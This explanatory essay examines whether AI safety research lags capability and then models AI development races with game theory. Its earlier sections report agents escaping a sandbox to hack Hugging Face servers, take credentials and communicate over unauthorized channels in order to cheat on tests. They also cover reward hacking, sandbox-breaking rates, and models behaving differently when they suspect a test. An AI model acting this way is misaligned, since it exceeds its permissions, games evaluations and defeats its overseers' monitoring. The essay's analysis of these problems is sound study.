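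This retreat is only partly bad news. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey's team has found it feasible to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The method is now in practical use even though its original goal has become harder to reach, which could reasonably be judged as progress or as failure.

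Many developers rely instead on reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee. It also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading this reasoning.

### The Hugging Face incident

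In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when the agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through an unauthorized channel.

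The agents were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. The attempts didn't raise their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's customers were unaffected, but the company called the incident a "warning shot" and halted some of its training.

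Two METR staff and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They wrote that, apart from noted exceptions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This gives readers more information for judging the investigation than they have for METR's study of Anthropic.

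OpenAI already had methods that would probably have prevented much of the damage. It had left off the safeguards it applies to the models it sells, to see what the models could do without them. When it later tested a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had software that monitored chains of thought, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Staff had noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what it meant.

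The incident resembles the year when the EU had imposed duties but could not yet enforce them, in that safeguards existed but nobody applied them. A rule requiring the same monitoring for internal tests as for commercial products might have helped, but more safety research would not have helped much.

That explanation has limits. OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident, so a retrospective test overstates how well the monitor would have worked at the time. Such a monitor also depends on models writing out their reasoning, which they are doing less reliably. The agents' motive also points to an unsolved problem called reward hacking, in which models trained to earn high scores learn to get them in unintended ways. OpenAI found that both complicated cheating and unauthorized messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model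 behind the incident. Researchers had described reward hacking a decade earlier, in a boat-racing game where an agent circled to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping from test environments to cheat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, treats the OpenAI incident as a warning for the whole industry. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei is arguing for a slowdown, and he gives no calculation for this forecast. It is harder to dismiss his underlying point that if models misbehave just as often but can do more, the harm grows.

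### Misbehaviour has fallen in some tests

Published test results are more encouraging than the incident. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) shows very large differences between models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
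| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat least, which suggests that cheating is not an unavoidable result of high capability. OpenAI has the lowest rate, even though its agents had hacked Hugging Face a few months earlier, but the tracker only began in December, so it cannot show how much OpenAI's models had changed in between. The cheating rates of Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how any one of its models behaves.

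Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and recorded how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, the rate fell by more than 90 percent while the ability to find software flaws improved. This is evidence against the view that safety inevitably falls further behind capability with each generation.

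Even when developers report a real fall in their models' rate of misbehaviour, however, the risk to the public can grow. The expected harm is the number of runs, multiplied by the chance of misbehaviour in each run and by the average harm when it happens. If the chance falls to a tenth but companies run agents twenty times as often, the number of incidents doubles. If the agents can also do more damage than before, the total harm rises further.

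### When a model suspects a test

Test results are useful only if a model behaves the same way outside the test, and models increasingly show signs of recognizing that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

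Suppose a model breaks the rules in 40 percent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If the old version never suspected a test and an otherwise identical new version suspects one in 90 percent of test runs, the measured rate falls from 40 to 4 percent. The rate falls only because the new version recognizes tests more often, and it may behave as badly as before in real use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

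This is a reason to doubt Anthropic's figures, but it doesn't prove that they are misleading. Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as Mythos 5.2, even though Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, so the rate of voiced suspicion does not seem to explain the scores. However, a model may suspect a test without writing that down. A model that suspects a test also doesn't necessarily behave better because of it. In July, many of OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about how the test would be graded, and that made them persist with the hacking.

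Interpretability may help with this even in its reduced form. If researchers can find the internal activity that corresponds to suspecting a test, they can suppress it, run the test again and see whether the model behaves worse. Nanda cited Anthropic's work on test awareness in an earlier model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, as one influence on his change of direction. Developers can also check test results against records of customer use, which are harder to fake but contain few examples of serious misconduct.

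### "Linear at best"

Yampolskiy contrasts exponential growth in AI capability with linear progress in safety. Evidence supports the exponential growth, at least for software tasks whose results can be checked. Whether safety progress is linear depends on the unit used to measure it.

In Anthropic's sandbox results, misbehaviour fell by about 36 percentage points between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. It can fall by only another 3 before it reaches zero, so progress on that scale must slow down. But in the same results, the average number of scenarios per violation rose from about 2.6 to 32. That is more than three and a half doublings between a model already in use in June 2026 and one that Anthropic assessed in November. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would have doubled about one and a half times in those five months. By this measure, safety is improving much faster than capability.

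Two results from one company's test are not enough to support that conclusion, but the calculation is no more arbitrary than Yampolskiy's contrast. If a graph had hours of work on one axis and some safety score on the other, the point where the two curves crossed would depend on the choice of scales. Even the time horizon covers only some kinds of capability, and a model's ability to deceive an overseer might grow at a different rate.

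Whether a safety method works depends on the system it is used on. Software that reliably catches a weak model's misconduct may be useless against a stronger one. Some safety results therefore stop applying as models become more capable, so adding up past results would overstate what researchers can now do.

### Measuring the lag in months

Researchers could get around the missing unit by measuring time, as the legal comparisons did. For each dangerous capability, the lag would be the time from when a model first shows it to when independent testers confirm that a safeguard works against it. The lag would be negative if the safeguard were confirmed first, which is what a cautious developer should want.

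The same calculation used for slow laws then applies to slow safeguards, with the lag *L* replacing the time a law takes. The time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before the safeguard is ready.

| Time to a validated safeguard | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
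| 24 months | 11-fold | 102-fold |

Safety researchers who still take a year are therefore further behind than they used to be. To stay in the same position relative to capability, they would have to cut that year to about six months. This version of the widening claim can be tested without a unit of safety, but someone would have to measure *L*, and no public list of such lags seems to exist.

The OpenAI incident gives one rough measure of the lag. An agent left the first unauthorized message on 12 May 2026, and the alert that exposed the activity came 68 days later, on 19 July. OpenAI described its new controls on 26 August, 106 days after the first message, or about one doubling of the time horizon. The full lag is longer, because some of those controls were still unfinished and OpenAI's description isn't independent confirmation that they work. For reward hacking in general, the lag has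 passed ten years and hasn't ended.

Such a list would have to include unsolved problems, since these are the hardest and omitting them would make the average lag look short. Testers would have to agree on what counts as confirmation, and a test that the model recognizes should not qualify. The list would also have to show when companies used each safeguard, since deployment was the missing step in July.

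### Can AI do the safety research?

The main hope for shortening the lag is that AI will do much of the safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company now has the equivalent of a research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and argues that such a system could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI.

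If AI sped up safety and capability research equally, the relative gap would not change, because halving both the lag (*L*) and the doubling time (*d*) leaves *L*/*d* the same. Suppose instead that capability research becomes twice as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast. A 12-month lag shrinks to 8 months, but the doubling time shrinks from 7 months to 3.5, so the horizon grows almost fivefold during the lag, compared with 3.3-fold before. The hope therefore depends on AI helping safety more than capability.

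METR has some direct evidence on this because it asked models to do part of its own job, designing new tests for AI systems. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. A year earlier, METR had rated their test designs "clearly below the bar", and it rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

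One would expect this from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, works best when a computer can recognize success. Much capability research is like this, because researchers can see whether a change raises a benchmark score or makes training cheaper. A proof that a model will behave well in a situation nobody has tried is much harder to score. But choosing a new research direction requires judgement in either field, and some safety work is easy to check, such as finding a hole in a sandbox or a prompt that gets past a filter. AI should help with those parts of safety soon, and OpenAI is already building automated attacks to test its own isolation measures.

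Davidson's doubts about computing power suggest that extra AI labour could help some safety research more than capability research. If capability researchers run short of computers for large experiments, the extra labour will do less for them than for safety projects that need many hours of careful analysis but few large training runs. It is unclear which safety projects fit that description, since studies of frontier models can also be expensive.

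Amodei gives a different reason to expect safety to catch up. He thinks slowing AI in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently enough for researchers to study the dangers that matter. He thinks current models can, so each month of research is now more useful. If he is right, capability growth has made safety research more productive, and the work in the 2019 papers may have been slow because researchers had nothing suitable to test. But the next generation of models may not be more instructive still, and an experiment that goes wrong may do more damage by then.

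Someone also has to check the AI's safety research. An automated researcher that cheats in even 1 percent of runs might report that a safeguard works when it doesn't, and the error would be hardest to spot in the areas where people most need help. Using a second model to check the first makes sense if the two fail independently, but in July, OpenAI's agents adopted goals from one another, and some dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead. Until developers can verify such work with little effort, human review will limit how fast automated safety research can proceed, whereas engineers trying to raise a benchmark score can check their work by running the benchmark.

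## How can developers who all want safety end up with less of it?

The time safety researchers have depends largely on how fast companies choose to build, and some of the people who set that pace have said they would rather go slower. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to make. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and uses game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to examine why coordination is hard. A much simpler example than the paper's shows how people who sincerely want more safety can end up choosing less.

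### Two labs and one prize

To use invented numbers, suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses to be Careful, doing all the safety work it thinks necessary, or Fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a lone Fast lab wins 90 percent of the time. A Careful winner always keeps the prize, while a Fast winner has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which the prize is destroyed and each lab loses a further amount *L*.

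A lab's expected payoff is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up.

- If both labs are Careful, each wins half the time and expects 0.5 × 100 = 50.
- A Fast lab facing a Careful one wins 90 percent of the time and keeps the prize in 80 percent of those cases, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so it expects 72 − 0.18*L*.
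- A Careful lab facing a Fast one wins 10 percent of the time but suffers from the same catastrophes, so it expects 10 − 0.18*L*.
- If both are Fast, each wins half the time and keeps the prize in 80 percent of those cases, which is worth 40. The winner is now certain to be a Fast lab, so the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2 and each lab expects 40 − 0.2*L*.

Both labs prefer being Careful together to being Fast together, since 50 is more than 40 − 0.2*L* even if *L* is zero. But neither lab can choose for both. If its rival is Careful, a lab gains by going Fast when 72 − 0.18*L* is more than 50, or when *L* is below about 122. If its rival is Fast, it gains by going Fast when 40 − 0.2*L* is more than 10 − 0.18*L*, or when *L* is below 1,500.

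The second limit is so much higher because a Fast rival will probably win and may cause the catastrophe anyway. A lab that speeds up against such a rival gains 30 in expected prize money but raises the chance of catastrophe only from 18 to 20 percent.

| Expected payoff to a lab | *L* = 50 | *L* = 500 | *L* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It is Fast, rival Careful | 63 | −18 | −288 |
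| It is Careful, rival Fast | 1 | −80 | −350 |
| Both Fast | 30 | −60 | −360 |

### One example, three games

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It is stable in this sense, but it need not be good for anyone.

When *L* is below 122, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going Fast whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to go Fast, even though both prefer joint care. At *L* = 50, each gets 30 instead of the 50 it would get under joint care.

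When *L* is between 122 and 1,500, the two labs are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each wants to be Careful if and only if the other is. This game has two equilibria in which both labs make a definite choice. At *L* = 500, a lab whose rival is Careful would lower its payoff from 50 to −18 by going Fast, so joint care is stable. But a lab whose rival is Fast would lower its payoff from −60 to −80 by becoming Careful, so racing is stable too.

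When *L* is above 1,500, each lab does best by being Careful whatever its rival does, so the labs need no agreement. A lab that still goes Fast has made a mistake or misjudged the danger.

In the broad sense, a "coordination failure" is any outcome that all parties like less than another they could reach by acting together. Racing fits this description in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. In the narrow sense, the better outcome must also be stable, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses "collective action problem" in a similarly broad way. It adapts a stricter definition, under which defecting must be in each party's interest whatever the others do. In the adapted version, defecting need only be in each party's interest given what that party expects the others to do.

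*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, finds the same switch between games in a model with simpler choices. Each side either builds a superintelligent AI or pauses, and a lone builder always gets there first. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm from losing control of the AI, and *q* the chance of losing control. A joint pause is worth zero and building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, so building alone is worse once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good is in an assurance game once the chance of losing control passes 10 percent.

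In the essay's basic model, pausing is the better reply to a rival who builds only if catastrophe is certain. The side that pauses cannot win, so it only gives up its chance at the prize. The two-lab example has a range where Careful is a lab's best choice whatever its rival does, because a Careful lab has a 10 percent chance of beating a Fast one. If that chance were zero, a lab would answer Fast with Fast however large *L* was.

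### Enforcement or assurance

In the prisoner's dilemma, promises and inspections are not enough by themselves. At *L* = 50, a lab with proof that its rival is Careful can still raise its payoff from 50 to 63 by going Fast, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 29 for going Fast would make Careful the better choice whatever the rival did. A fine between 13 and 29 would turn the game into an assurance game, because it would exceed the 13 that a lab gains by going Fast against a Careful rival but not the 29 it gains by going Fast against a Fast one.

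Making the Fast lab pay for the damage may not be enough to deter it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into discounting (valuing later payoffs less), the hazard a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. The two-lab example has only the last two. A lab that goes Fast alone at *L* = 50 imposes an expected loss of 9 on its rival. If it had to compensate the rival, it would still expect 54, more than the 50 it would expect if neither lab went Fast, because going Fast also shifts much of the prize to it.

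In the assurance game, a lab needs confidence that its rival will be Careful. At *L* = 500, Careful beats Fast by 68 if the rival is Careful and loses to it by 20 if the rival is Fast. If *p* is the chance that the rival is Careful, Careful is the better choice when 68*p* is more than 20(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 23 percent. The required confidence is 84 percent at *L* = 150, 65 percent at *L* = 200 and 6 percent at *L* = 1,000. Fines would work here too, but verification can be enough, since a lab that knows its rival is Careful has no reason to cheat. Askell and colleagues note more generally that any change of payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

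The labs may also disagree about *L*. If one believes it is 50 and the other believes it is 500, the first will go Fast whatever the other does, and the second, expecting this, will go Fast too. Inspectors could not help, because they would only confirm that the first lab is going Fast. Better evidence about the danger might help if it convinced the first lab. RAND, a research organisation, also bases its model of a race between states on the benefits and risks the states perceive.

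Repetition can partly replace a fine. Suppose the labs at *L* = 50 play repeatedly, and each stays Careful until the other goes Fast, after which both go Fast for good. A lab that goes Fast first now gains 13 in that round but loses 20 in every later one. Cooperation is then stable if the chance of another round is always at least 39 percent. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can resemble a stag hunt for this reason. They add that AI development may be a race to stay ahead, with no finish line. If one victory ends the race instead, the loser has no later round in which to retaliate.

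### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaces the choice between Careful and Fast with a sliding scale. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A weak team can easily overtake a strong one by cutting safety when *μ* is small, but capability usually decides the race when *μ* is large.

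Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, teams are fully safe. With more teams, each expects to win less often, so its own caution is worth less to it.

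When *μ* and *e* (the teams' enmity) are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero.

Information has a less obvious effect. The table applies their formulas to three cases.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
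|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that learns it has a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that full information can be safer than private information when enmity and *μ* are low, as in the last row. Adding teams can also lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, *μ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

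The warning about information depends on the strong assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states racing to build a dangerous military technology, where the leader only has better odds of winning. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In the published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. The case for having developers disclose their progress therefore depends partly on how much a small lead improves their odds.

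Enmity in this model is closely related to *L* in the two-lab example, where winning is worth 100, losing to a safe rival 0 and catastrophe −*L*. Those payoffs give an enmity of 100/(100 + *L*), which is 0.5 if *L* is 100 but only about 0.17 if *L* is 500. Enmity equals 1 when *L* is 0, so the alarming results at *e* = 1 apply to developers who see catastrophe as no worse than coming second.

### Developers who copy the winner

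Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams work out the equilibrium. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume only that developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. In their model, pairs drawn from 100 virtual developers race through *W* rounds for a final prize *B*, and earn a smaller benefit in each round. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and move *s* times as fast. However, each has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains, and a chance in each round of being caught and earning nothing for that round.

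When the prize is close and large, the small benefits hardly matter. Two safe developers each earn *B*/2*W* per round on average. Two unsafe ones finish *s* times as fast but keep their gains with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. Both do better with safety when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

Copying favours safety only at a higher level of risk. In a large population, a strategy's success depends on its average payoff against a safe and an unsafe opponent. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one and half from another unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. The totals are three halves of the prize for the unsafe developer and one half for the safe one, so safety spreads only when *p* is more than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

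If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because everyone would gain from safety but unsafe behaviour spreads as developers copy one another. Above 78 percent, safety spreads without regulation. They argue that below 33 percent, regulation would hold back innovation that benefits developers as a group.

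The dilemma zone includes both earlier games. An unsafe developer gains by racing against a safe one only if *p* is below 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 67 percent here. Below 67 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. From 67 to 78 percent, it is an assurance game, but copying still leads the population to the worse equilibrium. The two-lab example has a similar range. Joint care becomes stable at *L* = 122, but a lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to choose Careful or Fast will choose Fast until *L* reaches 260.

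Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins. But when the final prize is so distant that the benefits of each round matter more, safe behaviour usually prevails, and the remaining dilemma is that developers may be more cautious than is good for them. The case for regulating safety is therefore strongest when developers believe a decisive breakthrough is near.

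The recommendation to leave low-risk races alone needs more caution than the mathematics suggests, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average benefit to developers and don't count harm to people outside the race. This is also true of their extension in which developers share the setback, which leaves the thresholds for a short race unchanged. With *s* at 1.5, they recommend no restraint at a 30 percent chance of disaster, because (1 − 0.3) × 1.5 is slightly more than 1. A member of the public with no share in the prize would weigh that risk differently.

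Follow-up models tested a way to avoid punishing harmless speed. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that sanctioning all unsafe behaviour reduces it in the dilemma zone but also suppresses beneficial innovation elsewhere. Sanctioning only developers who had voluntarily promised to be safe avoids suppressing that innovation. There is also some evidence from human participants. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development, which resembles the behaviour of the weak teams in *Racing to the Precipice*.

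### Racing for something not worth having

Real companies also have to divide limited staff and computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of mental work. Using more of these resources for speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while using more for safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

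If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. The two-lab example suggests why. If ten labs are all Fast and one becomes Careful, another Fast lab will probably win instead, so the Careful lab gives up its chance of winning and hardly reduces the danger. This result applies to a fixed pool of resources, so it doesn't show what happens if a new firm brings its own.

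Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from achieving it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains the racing by saying that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the two-lab example at *L* = 500, two Fast labs expect −60 each. Both would be better off if neither had started, but a lab that quit and left its Fast rival to win would do worse, expecting −100.

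The same critical number determines whether limits on resources help. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. Above the critical number, it also raises the risk of doom, so limiting computing power makes the race safer. Below that number, extra resources lower the risk and a limit can backfire, probably because a firm with a prize worth protecting spends part of any extra money on protecting it. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain. To follow this advice, a regulator would need to know whether an industry was above or below the critical number, which depends on how likely and how bad firms think doom is.

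Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can gain. This works only if a firm finds caution more attractive when its rival is cautious. In the two-lab example, if one lab commits to Careful at *L* = 500, its rival also chooses Careful and the first lab gets a payoff of 50. At *L* = 50, the rival chooses Fast and the committed lab gets only 1. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a government-backed project that puts safety first could make private firms more careful.

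### When each firm can see the other stop

In most of these models, developers choose without seeing their rivals' choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can watch each other. Each advances its technology at the same steady speed until it permanently stops. The danger at any moment depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and it disappears once both have stopped. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. At low risk, each firm keeps going whatever the other does, while at high risk, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

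Two firms will stop racing at some point, without a treaty or fine, if each sees immediately when the other stops and the danger eventually outweighs the gains from pulling ahead. A firm left racing alone would stop once the percentage gain in profit from further progress no longer exceeded the rate of disaster. Its rival can work this out, so the rival can stop at that point knowing that the other firm will follow.

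The firms can still go too far, because each ignores the profit its progress takes from the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the firms' joint profits would be highest if both stopped at a technology level of about 1.0. Every equilibrium reaches at least 1.9, and some may go as far as 3.5, where the rate of disaster is nearly three times the rate at 1.0. Transparency ends the race in this example, but at a higher level than the firms would choose together.

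Delays in learning that a rival has stopped make matters worse. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In the model's main illustration, taking the unit of time as a year, this happens when the average delay is over 15 years. The threshold is so high because endless racing is fatal in the model, so even a small chance that the rival will follow in time makes stopping worthwhile. The threshold also depends on the assumption that each firm is certain its rival is rational.

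Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that a rival would never stop. If a firm's confidence that its rival is willing to stop is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring doesn't always help.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
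| About 7 to 28 months | Every equilibrium races to disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | A firm can gain by stopping first, because a rational rival soon follows |

When the delay is in the middle range, each firm learns whether the other has stopped soon enough that it would rather wait for proof, but not soon enough to risk stopping first. A modest improvement in inspection could therefore destroy an agreement that had rested on trust. The exact delays come from illustrative numbers, so they don't show how quickly an inspector would have to work in practice.

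These conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions that stopping is permanent and that it ends the danger. If firms can restart, threats to restart can keep a race going past the earlier limit, though they can also support a safer agreement to stop early. If danger remains after everyone stops, the risk's growth, rather than its level, restrains firms. Firms that already face severe risk may even race longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

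### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five conditions that make a company more willing to cooperate. One is high trust, meaning confidence that others will cooperate. The other four each concern one of the possible outcomes. In the two-lab example at *L* = 200, a lab must be at least 65 percent confident that its rival will be Careful before Careful is its own better choice. The table shows how a fairly small change in any one payoff would lower that requirement.

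| Condition | What would have to change | Payoff at *L* = 200 | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Joint care pays more | 50 becomes 64 | 48% |
| Low exposure | A Careful lab loses less to a Fast rival | −26 becomes −13 | 48% |
| Low advantage | Racing against a Careful rival pays less | 36 becomes 22 | 48% |
| Shared downside | Joint racing costs more | 0 becomes −13 | 48% |

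Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a lab learns that its rival now loses less by being Careful, it has reason to expect the rival to take more care, which makes taking care less risky for the lab itself. A broken promise can have the opposite effect, lowering trust and making care riskier.

To improve these conditions, Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about the risks and about how far companies' interests conflict, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. They don't ask companies to stop competing. Two firms can agree on a minimum of safety work and still try to build the better product, much as drug companies do.

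Askell and colleagues attribute the absence of a race to the bottom in industries like pharmaceuticals to regulation, liability and customers who punish unsafe products. They expect all three to be weaker for AI, because buyers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Industry bodies can partly make up for this. Askell and colleagues cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members accept inspections, as more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry. The nuclear scheme may have been more successful because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. This oversight would matter most if the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma.

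All this assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They present their argument as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model both possibilities. A first-mover advantage leads firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments, so that too few enter the market. The models also assume that safety work slows a lab down. If a safety method also improved a product, as human feedback did for chatbots, a lab would use it even in a race.

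Askell and colleagues usually assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. They warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. In an assurance game, a lab that becomes convinced its rivals will race has a good reason to race as well.

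## Is the pacing problem a coordination failure?

Two labs in a model can race even though both would rather be careful. Showing that the same thing causes the real pacing problem requires defending three premises about actual companies and governments.

1. The main actors would prefer a slower pace if all of them slowed down together.
2. An actor that slows down alone loses a lot and hardly slows the field.
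3. The usual remedy is a common rule, but states make such rules, and states are slow and compete with one another.
4. The gap therefore persists, although few people want it.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 staff at the leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

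### Do the main actors want a slower pace?

The staff asked for the option of slowing down, so a signature doesn't prove that someone wants a slowdown now. Amodei did ask for one in September. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among those who agreed with him.

A company risks little by agreeing to a collective slowdown that nobody expects to happen. It can also have selfish reasons to want a common limit, which might protect a leader's position or give a laggard time to catch up. Simon Chesterman, a law professor, argues in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* that the largest companies call for regulation at least partly in the hope that friendly rules will raise their competitors' costs. Bueno de Mesquita offers a more charitable explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor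 speed over safety*, which is that common rules reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety. Public calls for regulation are consistent with both explanations. Better evidence for the premise would be a company supporting a rule that burdened it more than its rivals.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, rejects a joint slowdown. "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote in September (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). He concluded that customers and legal liability already give every lab a strong reason to build safely, and added that Meta had delayed its Muse agents for several months to improve their safety and security without first calling on anyone else to wait.

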